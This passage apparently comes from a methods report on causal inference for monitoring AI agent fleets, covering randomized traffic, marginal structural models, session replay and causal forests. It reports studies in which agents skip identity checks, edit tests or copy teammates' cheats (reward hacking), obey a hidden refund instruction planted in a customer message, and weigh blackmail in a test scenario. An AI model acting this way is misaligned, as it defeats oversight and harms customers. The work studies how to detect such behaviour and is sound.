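Athey and colleagues group cases by what chance produced and then compare outcomes, whereas Lee groups runs by outcome and then looks for differences in behavior. Lee's findings could still help an operator, because the use of unusual tools may be a warning sign even if it doesn't cause failure. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the least usual tools, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes the restarted runs would follow the usual tools as closely as successful runs did. As a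 better test, Lee proposes copying runs at that point, steering one copy back toward the usual tools and leaving the other alone.

### Randomizing a small share of traffic

An operator that controls its dispatcher can randomize requests deliberately instead of waiting for it to happen by accident. The retailer could assign 2% of new requests at random to either an agent with a long history or a fresh agent, and route the rest as usual. At 3,000 requests a day, the experiment would include 60 a day and take about 47 days to collect 1,400 for each group. If a long history adds 2 points to the skip rate, the experiment would cause at most about 28 extra skipped checks. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% at this rate would take well over a year.

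Random traffic can also help test routing rules the retailer has never used. Athey and colleagues cite research on news recommendations that did this with a random slice of traffic. Suppose the dispatcher sends 1,000 requests to one of two pools with equal probability, and a proposed rule would have made the same choice for about 500 of them. The skip rate in those 500 estimates the rate under the proposed rule.

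The retailer should randomize whole sessions if a switch partway through would mix the conditions. LiteLLM is a tool that routes requests to models, and its documentation page *Prompt Caching* describes settings that keep a conversation on one model and one deployment. The setting for sessions is off by default.

If even a small experiment seems too risky, the operator can run an alternative system on live inputs without letting it affect customers. Chou and colleagues call this "shadow" logging in *From More to Better*. The retailer could give the same request to a fresh agent and to one with a long history, let only one act, and record whether each tries to look up the customer. The shadow agent can't issue a real refund or get a reply from the customer, so this works best for an agent's first few steps.

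### When agents share servers

Randomizing individual agents can give a misleading estimate if the agents affect one another. Suppose 100 agents share one identity-lookup tool, and the retailer doubles the workload of 50 of them. The extra lookups slow the tool for everyone, so the other 50 agents skip more checks too. If agents skip 3% of checks when none has a doubled workload and 5% when all do, the full effect is 2 percentage points. But during the experiment, the rates might be 4.5% in the half with doubled workloads and 3.8% in the other half, a difference of only 0.7 points.

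A switchback design avoids this by changing the condition for all the agents at once. The retailer could divide each day into six four-hour blocks and flip a coin before each block to decide whether all the agents get the double workload. Strict alternation would be a mistake because, with six blocks a day, the same hours would get the double workload every day.

Effects can carry over from one block to the next. Requests left over from a busy block lengthen the queue in the following one, so the analyst might discard the first hour of each block. Longer blocks lose a smaller share of their data but leave fewer blocks to compare. Discarding an hour does not help with notes that agents save during a busy block and read days later, so the retailer might have to clear those notes between blocks.

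Because requests in the same block tend to be alike, the number of blocks matters more than the number of requests. With 375 usable requests per block and a correlation of 0.02 between requests in the same block, detecting a rise in the violation rate from 3% to 5% would take about 34 blocks of each kind, or 11 to 12 days. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% would take more than 100 days. The whole fleet would work under the condition that may cause violations during every busy block.

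A quasi-experiment on existing records causes no extra skipped checks and can cover events from months ago. Its main drawbacks are the analyst's time and the risk of a wrong assumption, which more data won't fix. A randomized experiment takes more work to set up and may expose customers to harm, but the analyst no longer has to argue that busy and quiet periods were otherwise alike.

The retailer could reduce the harm by randomizing when it adds agents instead of when it increases the workload. If it can afford extra agents for only some busy hours, it could choose those hours by lottery, so no customer would face a longer queue than usual. The lottery would show the effect of adding agents. Using it as an instrument for the backlog would be harder, because the extra agents start with short histories, which could reduce skipped checks independently of the backlog.

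## How can the effect of an agent's history be separated from the work that produced it?

An agent's history is partly a product of its own earlier mistakes, so ordinary adjustment cannot separate the effect of that history from the effect of the work that produced it. Epidemiological methods for this problem weight sessions according to how likely their histories were, or remove the effect of one step at a time. An operator can get stronger evidence by randomizing something at each step, or by rerunning a saved session with its history changed. When agents can read one another's work, the analyst also has to account for behavior that spreads between them.

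### Errors that are both cause and effect

Suppose a refund agent gets a difficult request and enters the wrong order number. The supervisor program rejects the work, and the rejection becomes part of the agent's history. The rejection may then make the agent more likely to get the next order number wrong, which would lead to another rejection.

An analyst wants to know whether rejections lead to skipped identity checks. Errors are a confounder, because they lead to rejections and may also make skipped checks more likely. But earlier rejections cause some of these errors, which makes those errors part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) describes the same problem in AIDS treatment. Doctors may interrupt a patient's drugs after seeing symptoms of pneumonia. Those symptoms predict death,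 but the earlier treatment also affects them.

Imagine 20,000 sessions in which an agent handles three requests. The supervisor accepts or rejects the work on the first two, and the analyst looks at whether the agent skips the identity check on the third. Suppose that:

- The supervisor rejects the first piece of work in half of the sessions, at random.
- Agents make an error on the second request in 50% of sessions after a rejection, and in 20% after an acceptance.
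- The supervisor rejects 80% of second pieces of work that contain an error, and 20% of those that don't.
- Agents skip the check on the third request 2% of the time, plus 10 percentage points if they made an error on the second request, plus 2 points if the supervisor rejected that work.

If every session had two rejections, the skip rate would be 2 + (0.5 × 10) + 2 = 9%. If no session had any, it would be 2 + (0.2 × 10) = 4%. The true effect of two rejections is therefore 5 percentage points.

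The two obvious comparisons both misestimate the effect of rejections on how often agents skip checks. Agents skip 12% of checks in sessions with two rejections and 2.6% in sessions with none. This gap of 9.4 points overstates the effect because errors on the second request made the second rejection more likely. Comparing only sessions with the same error status shrinks the gap to 2 points, which is too small because it leaves out the errors that the first rejection caused.

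Adjusting for errors can also create a false association, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. Suppose some customers give confusing answers, which make both errors and skipped checks more likely, but the records don't show which customers these are. A rejection may also cause errors, so among sessions with errors, those without an earlier rejection are more likely to involve a confusing customer. The confusing customers lead to more skipped checks in those sessions, which makes the first rejection look less harmful than it is.

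These biases can reverse a result. In Shinozaki and Suzuki's invented data, being exposed at two points in time lowers the risk of the outcome from 66% to 48%. If the analyst ignores the variable in between, exposure appears to raise the risk from 39% to 51%. With the usual adjustment, the risk appears to be 59% either way.

### Weighting whole histories

A marginal structural model describes what the average outcome would be if every session had the same sequence of conditions. For two possible rejections, it could be

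E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = α + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂,

where a₁ is 1 if the supervisor rejects the first piece of work and 0 if it accepts it, and a₂ is the same for the second. In the example, α is 4%, β₁ is 3 points and β₂ is 2 points.

To estimate these numbers, the analyst weights each session by the inverse of the probability of the decisions it received:

w = 1 / [P(A₁ | L₁) × P(A₂ | L₁, A₁, L₂)].

Here A₁ and A₂ are the supervisor's actual decisions, L₁ is what the records show before the first decision, and L₂ is what they show between the two, such as an error. These are the sessions with two rejections or none:

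| First work | Error on second request | Second work | Sessions | Skip rate | Weight | Weighted sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Yes | Rejected | 4,000 | 14% | 2.5 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | No | Rejected | 1,000 | 4% | 10 | 10,000 |
| Accepted | Yes | Accepted | 400 | 12% | 10 | 4,000 |
| Accepted | No | Accepted | 6,400 | 2% | 2.5 | 16,000 |

For the first row, the weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5. After weighting, each group represents all 20,000 sessions. Errors now appear in 50% of the sessions with two rejections and 20% of those with none, the shares that the first decision alone would produce. The weighted skip rates are 9% and 4%, which gives the correct estimate of 5 percentage points.

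Analysts usually multiply each weight by the probability of the same decisions, calculated without L₁ and L₂. These stabilized weights vary less. In the example, they range from about 0.6 to 3.4 instead of 2.5 to 10, and the answer is the same.

Shinozaki and Suzuki stress that the weights and the model are separate and can each be wrong. An analyst might simplify the model by assuming that every rejection adds the same number of points. If a fifth rejection does far more harm than a first, that model will be wrong even if all the weights are right.

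The weights are right only if the records include everything that affects both the supervisor's decisions and the agent's later behavior. This is hard to ensure in medicine, because a doctor may notice things that never reach the patient's file. But a supervisor program receives only its input, which the operator can save. If the supervisor is a language model, the operator could also estimate the probability of a rejection by running it 100 times on the same input and taking the share of runs that end in rejection.

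Like other weighting methods, this one needs overlap, meaning that each decision could have gone either way. It therefore fails if the supervisor always rejects a wrong order number. Even with overlap, long histories can produce extreme weights because the probabilities multiply. A session with six decisions that each had a 20% chance would get an unstabilized weight of 15,625 and could outweigh thousands of ordinary sessions.

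### Working back from the last rejection

G-estimation starts with the most recent decision and works backward. Among sessions with the same first decision and error status, the second rejection raises the skip rate by 2 points. The analyst subtracts those 2 points from every session that had a second rejection to estimate what would have happened without it.

The analyst then compares sessions by their first decision. Before the subtraction, the average skip rate was 8.0% after a first rejection and 4.6% after a first acceptance. With the subtraction, the rates are 7.0% and 4.0%, so the first rejection adds 3 points. This comparison doesn't adjust for errors on the second request, so it still counts the errors that the first rejection caused. The two effects again add up to 5 points.

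With more complicated histories, software looks for the effect ψ that makes Y − ψA unrelated to the decision A among sessions with similar histories. The effect can also vary with the history; for example, a rejection might do more harm after the agent has made several errors. G-estimation needs the same complete records as weighting, plus a correct model of how the effect varies. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) notes that analysts have rarely used this type of model, partly because they lack convenient software.

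### A coin flip at every step

An operator can avoid the need for complete records by randomizing interventions within the session. If each intervention is decided at random, regardless of what has happened so far, errors earlier in the session can't confound its effect. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomized at every point in a session where they could intervene. Their design comes from trials of health apps. In one 120-day trial, described in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), software repeatedly decided at random whether to remind participants to track their food.

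Sawarni and colleagues estimate what statisticians call a blip, the effect of intervening at one step on the final outcome:

b(h) = E[Y_t(1) − Y_t(0) | H_t = h].

H_t is the history before step t, and Y_t(1) and Y_t(0) are the final outcomes with and without an intervention at that step. The blip includes everything the intervention changes later in the session. Its size can depend on what happens at later steps, so the analyst has to specify whether later interventions continue at random or stop. If they continue, the analyst can estimate the blip directly from the data. If they stop, there may be few suitable sessions. With ten later steps, only about 1 session in 1,024 would have no further intervention. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use g-estimation to subtract the effects of later interventions.

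The method was tested on three benchmarks. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5 each handled 2,280 sessions with simulated customers. A coin flip decided whether a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed each proposed tool call before it ran. Review made GPT-5 nano more likely to complete its task, whether the call read data or changed it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing lookups of customers' account details helped.

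The researchers also used this benchmark to check g-estimation. They used the method to predict the benefit of nine review policies, such as reviewing only order lookups, and then ran 456 new sessions under each policy. The predictions and the new sessions both showed a benefit from all nine policies, and the measured benefit fell within the predicted 95% interval for eight.

In the second benchmark, ToolSandbox, which simulates a phone, each agent completed 3,096 sessions. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to time and calculation tools raised its score by 1.8 points on average (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool that constructs timestamps, the gain was 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of calls without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the larger effects may be chance. They suggest retesting promising tools in a separate experiment.

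The third test is closest to a working condition. In 1,218 sessions, Qwen3.5 Flash tried to solve coding problems, about half of which had contradictory tests. After each of its first five failed submissions, it received either a neutral note or one that encouraged it to break the rules, for example by editing the tests. The encouraging note raised the share of sessions with a violation by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and 9.4 points after the fifth. The effect was 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests passed and 0.3 points when fewer than half did.

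The experiment doesn't establish that repeated failure makes an agent easier to corrupt. The 95% intervals for the note's effect at the first and fifth failures overlap, at 0.6 to 6.1 and 2.9 to 15.9 points. More importantly, the researchers randomized the notes but not the failures. A session ended when the agent solved the problem, reported the contradiction or broke the rules, so the sessions that reached a fifth failure were a selected group. The note may have had more effect in those sessions because of the problems they involved.

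The retailer could measure the effect of rejections in the same way by having its supervisor flip a coin to decide whether to approve or reject each borderline piece of work. That would show how repeated rejections affect later work without rejecting anything clearly good or approving anything clearly bad.

### Running a session again with a different history

With agents, researchers can also change the history itself. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. They replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the longer context. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Every history had the same number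 of turns, so the errors caused the additional decline.

Larger models were also affected by earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were not. If a harness switches off reasoning when its queue is busy, an agent's past errors could therefore start to affect its later answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) suggests that one cause may be that models repeat earlier mistakes. When seven open models answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly, more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. Some would have matched by chance, since each question has only a few wrong options.

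Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames an agent's behavior on its history should run this kind of test. The researcher saves a session partway through, changes only the history, and lets the agent continue. They describe four kinds of change, which the retailer could apply to a session with several rejections:

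- Repair the history, by correcting the wrong order number and replacing the rejection with an acceptance.
- Keep the text but change its apparent source, for instance by attributing the error to a previous agent.
- Replace the rejections with neutral text of the same length.
- Add a rejection to a session that had none.

Six rejections can be replaced with neutral text of the same length, because deleting them would also shorten the context. The apparent source of the text can also matter. In an experiment cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, how often a model corrected identical wrong claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on whether the claims appeared in its own reasoning or came from another source, such as a user or a tool.

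The retailer should test many saved sessions instead of running one session thousands of times, because an effect found in one session may depend on that customer's request.

Editing the text measures only the effect of what the agent reads. To include the effect of what it did after a rejection, the operator has to rerun the agent from just before the rejection, this time with the supervisor accepting the work. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses a similar approach to find the step that caused a failure. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and the agent obeys. Shah's software repeats each step many times to measure how often the refund still goes out.

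Rerunning an early step also reruns every later one, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which rerunning still changes the outcome. This method found the right step in artificial examples where Shah knew the answer. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a suspect step and runs the steps after it, but sometimes it only predicts the outcome, which is weaker evidence.

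### What a rerun cannot reproduce

When an operator reruns a session, its history may no longer match the current state of accounts and orders. Suppose an agent sent a refund to the wrong card. If the operator removes the mistake from the history but leaves the refund in the account, the agent faces a contradiction that would not occur in normal work. If the session is old, the order may have shipped since, and the customer is no longer there to answer. Shah's examples use simulated tools because a rerun with real ones could send another refund.

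Saved sessions can also be incomplete even when the copies restored from them behave identically. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 points in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed rule chose the actions, so none of the variation came from a language model's randomness. At every point, five restored copies behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when 5% of tool calls failed and at 20 points when 20% failed. The saved files lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. After the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

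The operator should therefore compare restored copies with the original run, as well as with one another. Any differences may not matter much for averages, and the final result of the task never changed in this test. Exact replay may also be impossible with a hosted model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one with the same random seed, none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. But comparing averages over many runs doesn't require exact replay, as long as the operator treats the edited and unedited copies the same way.

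An agent may notice that its history has been edited. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences into its side of a conversation. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether the text was its own, it correctly said no in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where they had put the text, and it never disowned text it had written. Models also often went back to their usual answer without mentioning that anything was wrong. Hidden formatting tags revealed some edits, so the operator should give edited and unedited histories the same format.

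An edit that doesn't fit its surroundings can also hide a real effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models deciding whether to blackmail someone in an invented scenario. Inserting handwritten sentences against blackmail into a model's reasoning had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point. Text that the same model had written in other contexts also had little effect.

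Replacing a supervisor's message may cause fewer problems, because the agent didn't write it. The supervisor can write the alternative from the same context, as with the saved drafts in the previous section. But the agent's replies must fit the new message. If the new message no longer contains a rejection but the agent still apologizes, the history doesn't make sense.

### When history comes from other agents

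Some of what an agent reads comes from other agents. In the Free Systems experiment, notes from agents whose work had been rejected shifted the attitudes of the agents that read them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether actual rule-breaking spreads. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, counting each agent once per round. The agents worked on coding problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions prohibited. Most could open a shared record of their teammates' code.

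In most of the experiments, Vaid controlled what this record contained, so differences between conditions are good evidence of cause and effect. One experiment varied the number of teammates whose cheating the record marked as accepted:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

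Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in the record, it reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. One reason may be that every honest solution failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed agents how to pass it.

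Vaid also tested whether the effect lasted. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be chance. Restarting an agent may therefore remove much of the effect of what it has seen, even if it keeps its notes.

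### Did cheating neighbors cause cheating?

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. The remaining 191 agents saw what six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This comparison isn't randomized. Vaid chose the planted agents, the shape of each network and whether honest agents posted warnings. But apart from the planted cheater, the agents' own behavior determined who had a cheating neighbor. Anything that makes a whole network more likely to cheat would both give an agent more cheating neighbors and make that agent more likely to cheat.

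The problem the agents were working on is one such factor. Cheating spread on one of the two problems, but none of the 3,055 agents on the other cheated. If the 2% includes those agents, part of the gap comes from the difference between problems. Warnings could also contribute to the gap, because they discourage both an agent and its neighbors from cheating. Agents can also cheat without a cheating neighbor. In a related experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none of those that saw an empty record did.

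A fairer test would compare the planted cheater's neighbors with the other agents in the same network, in the first round after the cheat. In half of the network designs, every agent had six neighbors on a regular grid, so the cheater's location would be unrelated to how inclined the agents around it were to cheat. The sample would be small, with at most 72 such neighbors across all 12 networks.

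The evidence that cheating can spread therefore comes mainly from the experiments with controlled records. The 44% and 2% figures show how closely cheating clustered in these networks, but they don't measure how much one neighbor's cheating raises an agent's chance of cheating.

### Comparing whole teams

If behavior spreads from one agent to another, comparing individual agents can be misleading even when their conditions are randomly assigned. Agents with little work may learn from busy teammates to skip checks, just as agents that share a server can slow one another down. Sawarni and colleagues' estimates also assume that one session does not affect another.

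Suppose the retailer's agents can read their teammates' notes, and the skip rates are as follows:

| | Teammates' queues quiet | Teammates' queues busy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own queue quiet | 2% | 5% |
| Agent's own queue busy | 4% | 8% |

Among agents with busy teammates, having a busy queue raises an agent's skip rate by 3 points. But if the whole team goes from quiet to busy, the skip rate rises by 6 points. A comparison within a busy team would therefore miss half of the effect.

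One solution is to compare whole teams, where a team is all the agents that can read one another's notes, code or messages. The analyst can then use the methods described earlier, such as difference-in-differences, with each team as one unit. If the entire fleet shares one memory, it is a single team, and the analyst can compare it only with itself at other times.

The number of teams then matters more than the number of agents. In Vaid's networks, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, and 30% did when honest agents stayed silent. Each figure comes from 764 agents, but they were in only four networks of 191. Vaid also found more cheating in networks with random links than in tightly clustered ones (34% against 26%), but acknowledges that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

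Another solution is to define levels of exposure, as in the table of queues, and estimate the skip rate at each level. The levels should reflect how the behavior spreads. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the first accepted cheat raised cheating by 52 points, and two more added only 4. With agents like these, it would make sense to separate those that have seen no violation from those that have seen at least one.

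Exposure must also be comparable between agents. An agent that reads notes from 20 teammates is more likely to see a skipped check than one that reads notes from two, and it may do different work. The analyst can compare agents with the same number of teammates, or weight them by their probability of exposure. Assigning new agents to teams at random would help, but a team with many skipped checks may also get harder requests, which its new members would face too. The retailer could separate the effect of the skipped checks from that of the harder requests by giving copies of the same new agent the same request, with a teammate's skipped check in one copy's notes and a completed check in the other's.

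## How can an operator find which agents and tasks are most affected?

An average effect can hide a problem concentrated in a small share of the work. A causal forest is a machine-learning method that searches for the tasks on which a condition changes behavior most. An analyst can check its results on records the method has not used. It doesn't remove hidden confounding, and it needs a lot of data. When data are limited or only a few features seem likely to matter, comparing groups chosen in advance is often better.

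### An average that hides a concentrated effect

Suppose 40% of the retailer's refund requests are for a new card, and half of all requests, whatever the card, are in a language other than English. A busy queue mainly affects requests with both features:

| Requests | Share | Skip rate, quiet queue | Skip rate, busy queue | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New card, not in English | 20% | 2.5% | 8.0% | 5.5 points |
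| All others | 80% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 points |

The average effect is (0.2 × 5.5) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 1.5 percentage points. In 10,000 busy requests, the backlog causes 150 extra skipped checks, and 110 of them are in the 2,000 most affected requests. If the retailer can relieve the backlog for only 2,000 requests, choosing the most affected ones would prevent 110 skipped checks, while choosing at random would prevent about 30.

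Statisticians call the effect among requests with features x the conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Here x could be "refund, new card, Spanish, standard customer". The effect is still an average, because a backlog may affect two requests with the same recorded features differently.

### Why not test every group?

An analyst who estimates the effect in every group and picks the largest might lead the retailer to spend money on a group that is no more affected than the others. Suppose the true effect is 1.5 points in each of 100 groups, with 1,000 busy and 1,000 quiet requests per group. Chance alone would typically produce a largest estimate of about 3.5 points and a smallest of about −0.5.

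Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms, but it doesn't shrink the exaggerated estimates. The number of groups also grows quickly when features are combined. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs, and each pair divides the requests into four groups.

Clinical trials deal with this problem by naming their subgroups in advance, but that can miss strong effects that nobody expected (Wager and Athey, 2015, *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*). The same paper introduced causal forests, which search for such effects and still provide valid confidence intervals. *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) then presented the version used in the software package grf.

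### How a causal forest works

The software first makes two predictions from each request's features. One is m̂(x), the chance of a skipped check, without taking the queue into account. The other is ê(x), the chance that the queue is busy, called the propensity score. Each prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that request. The software then subtracts each prediction from what happened, which leaves two residuals, Y − m̂(X) for the skipped check and T − ê(X) for the busy queue.

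Residuals remove differences that the features already explain. If disputes often arrive in busy hours and often lead to skipped checks, both predictions will be high for disputes, so that pattern won't look like an effect of the backlog. In one of Athey and colleagues' simulations, with 20 features, 1,600 observations, confounding and varying effects, using residuals cut the mean squared error from 0.155 to 0.057.

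Next, the software grows a tree. It takes a random sample of requests and looks for the feature that best divides them into two groups with different effects. For groups of n₁ and n₂ requests out of n, it looks for a high value of

(n₁ × n₂ / n²) × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²,

where τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are the estimated effects. In the example, the effect is 3.0 points for new cards and 0.5 for other refunds, so splitting by card scores 0.4 × 0.6 × 2.5² = 1.5. Splitting by language scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.0² = 1.0. The tree therefore splits by card. Among new-card refunds, it then splits by language, which separates an effect of 5.5 points from one of 0.5. The final groups are called leaves.

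A tree can also split on a chance pattern. If the agent happened to skip checks for a few premium customers on busy afternoons, the tree might put premium customers in their own leaf, and those same few cases would then make the estimated effect in that leaf too large. Wager and Athey solve this with "honesty", which means that each tree uses half of its sample to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects. The second half is unlikely to contain the same chance pattern. Each tree divides its data anew, so the forest as a whole uses every request for both purposes.

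Finally, the software grows hundreds or thousands of trees and uses them to decide which past requests are most relevant to a request with features x. A past request gets a larger weight, αᵢ(x), if it often lands in the same leaf as x, especially when that leaf is small. The estimated effect is

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ))(Tᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(x)(Tᵢ − ê(Xᵢ))².

For a numerical check, suppose all the weight falls equally on new-card requests in other languages, and 60% of them met a busy queue. Their overall skip rate is (0.6 × 8.0) + (0.4 × 2.5) = 5.8%. Busy requests have a queue residual of 0.4 and an average skip residual of 2.2 points. For quiet requests, the figures are −0.6 and −3.3 points. The estimate is

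(0.6 × 0.4 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 3.3) / (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 1.32 / 0.24 = 5.5 points.

### Choosing the features

No one seems to have published a causal forest fitted to records from deployed agents. The retailer could start with the type of task, the language of the customer's first message, the customer's tier, the model version and the agent's available tools.

As with other adjustments, it should leave out anything the backlog may have changed, such as the tools the agent actually called, the number of retries or the length of the session. These features also can't be used for routing, because they aren't known when a request arrives.

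A condition may have started before the current request. If a backlog has lasted three hours, it may already have caused some of the earlier rejections in an agent's history. The analyst could count only rejections from before the backlog began.

If the first two predictions are good, the forest needs to consider splitting only on features that might change the effect, as Athey and Wager (2019) explain in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*. The hour of day belongs in the predictions because it affects both the backlog and the mix of work, but the retailer can leave it out of the forest if there is no reason to think the hour changes the effect. *Actionable Insights from Observational Data* (2026), a study of intensified English classes, makes the same distinction.

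A shorter list also makes the results easier to interpret. *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2026) simulated 10,000 observations in which two features changed the effect and 18 correlated features did not. The best of three methods for explaining the forest recovered the interaction between the two with an R² of only 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. An analyst should therefore be careful about naming the feature responsible. If requests in Spanish also go through a slower lookup tool, the forest may split on language even though the tool causes the difference.

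### Keeping related sessions together

Athey and Wager analyzed simulated data on 10,391 students in 76 schools, based on a real study of a program that encouraged students to believe they could become more intelligent. A causal forest seemed to show clear differences in the program's effect when they treated students as independent, but the evidence for those differences was no longer significant once they accounted for students being grouped by school.

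The first forest had fit patterns peculiar to particular schools. If students at one school happened to benefit unusually, the forest could use some of them to predict the effect on their schoolmates. This made it look accurate, but the patterns did not carry over to other schools.

In a fleet, sessions that share a queue, a customer or an afternoon can cause the same problem. Suppose a lookup tool failed on one busy afternoon, when many requests were in Portuguese. If sessions from that afternoon are in both the training data and the test data, the forest's results may falsely suggest that backlogs especially affect Portuguese requests. To prevent this, the software should sample whole groups of related sessions when it grows each tree, and predict for a session using only trees grown without any sessions from its group.

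The right grouping depends on how the retailer will use the result. The analyst should hold out whole queues if the goal is to predict what will happen on a new queue. If the goal is to decide how to run existing queues next month, holding out later weeks makes more sense, as does removing from the test data any customers who also appear in the training data.

### Does the ranking hold up?

A forest gives different estimates for different requests even when the true effect is the same for all of them, so a wide spread of estimates does not prove that the effect varies. To check whether it does, the analyst should fit the forest on one part of the records and test it on another.

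A calibration test checks whether the predicted differences are the right size. On the test data, the analyst fits

Y − m̂(X) = a × τ̄ × (T − ê(X)) + b × (τ̂(X) − τ̄) × (T − ê(X)) + error,

where τ̄ is the average predicted effect. If b is 1, the predicted differences are about right. If it is 0.5, the real differences are about half as large as predicted, and if it is near 0, the forest has found nothing useful. With schools kept together, Athey and Wager estimated b at 0.32, with a standard error of 0.31.

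The analyst can also rank the test requests by predicted effect and measure how much more the top group is affected than the average request. For the top share q, the gain is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | top q by predicted effect] − E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

For the retailer, the gain for the top 20% would be 5.5 − 1.5 = 4.0 points with a perfect ranking and zero with a useless one. The analyst can estimate the effect within each group with the doubly robust method.

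Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, applied this check to 2,542 US soldiers who had served in Afghanistan. They estimated that high combat stress raised the rate of post-traumatic stress disorder by 6.3 percentage points on average. They fitted a forest on 60% of the soldiers and tested it on the rest. Among the 20% with the largest predicted effects, the estimated effect was about 11 points larger than average, with a standard error of about 5. They estimated that sparing the 500 most affected soldiers from high stress would prevent about 90 cases, as many as sparing 1,300 chosen at random.

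Many searches for differences in effects find none. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, found no significant variation in effects in two trials of blood-pressure treatment, but clear variation for some campaigns in a large marketing trial. Their method can test any ranking, including one by risk. The retailer should test a ranking by risk this way, because the requests with the most skipped checks, such as the billing disputes in the earlier example, may not be those most affected by a backlog.

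The best way to confirm the forest's prediction is to run an experiment. During busy hours, the retailer could add a few agents and send them a random half of the new-card requests in other languages. About 250 requests in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point effect. To confirm that these requests are more affected than others, the retailer would also need to split a sample of other requests the same way, with about 475 requests in each of the four groups. The experiment would also test whether adding agents helps.

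### What a forest can't fix

A hidden confounder, such as customers' anger, can bias a forest's estimates, as it can with other adjustment methods. If customers who want a refund to a new card and write in other languages are angrier in busy hours, the forest's estimates could show that the backlog has a large effect on these requests even if it has none. The held-out records would contain the same angry customers, so the forest would pass both the calibration test and the ranking test. Only outside evidence, such as an experiment, could reveal the mistake. If the dispatcher picks between pools at random, the analyst can instead use an instrumental-variables version of the forest, which Athey, Tibshirani and Wager also developed.

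Overlap has to hold in every group the retailer wants to act on. If almost all requests in Finnish arrive in busy hours, the overall average may barely change, but the estimate for Finnish will be very unreliable. *Actionable Insights from Observational Data* kept only students whose estimated chance of taking the classes was between 2% and 98%.

Effects on rare behavior are also hard for a forest to estimate. In a leaf of ten busy and ten quiet requests, one skipped check changes the estimated effect by 10 percentage points. Averaging over many trees helps, but the signal remains weak. In the retailer's example, if half of the requests arrive when the queue is busy, chance accounts for about 80 times as much of the variance in skipped checks as the effect does. The retailer would probably need tens of thousands of requests.

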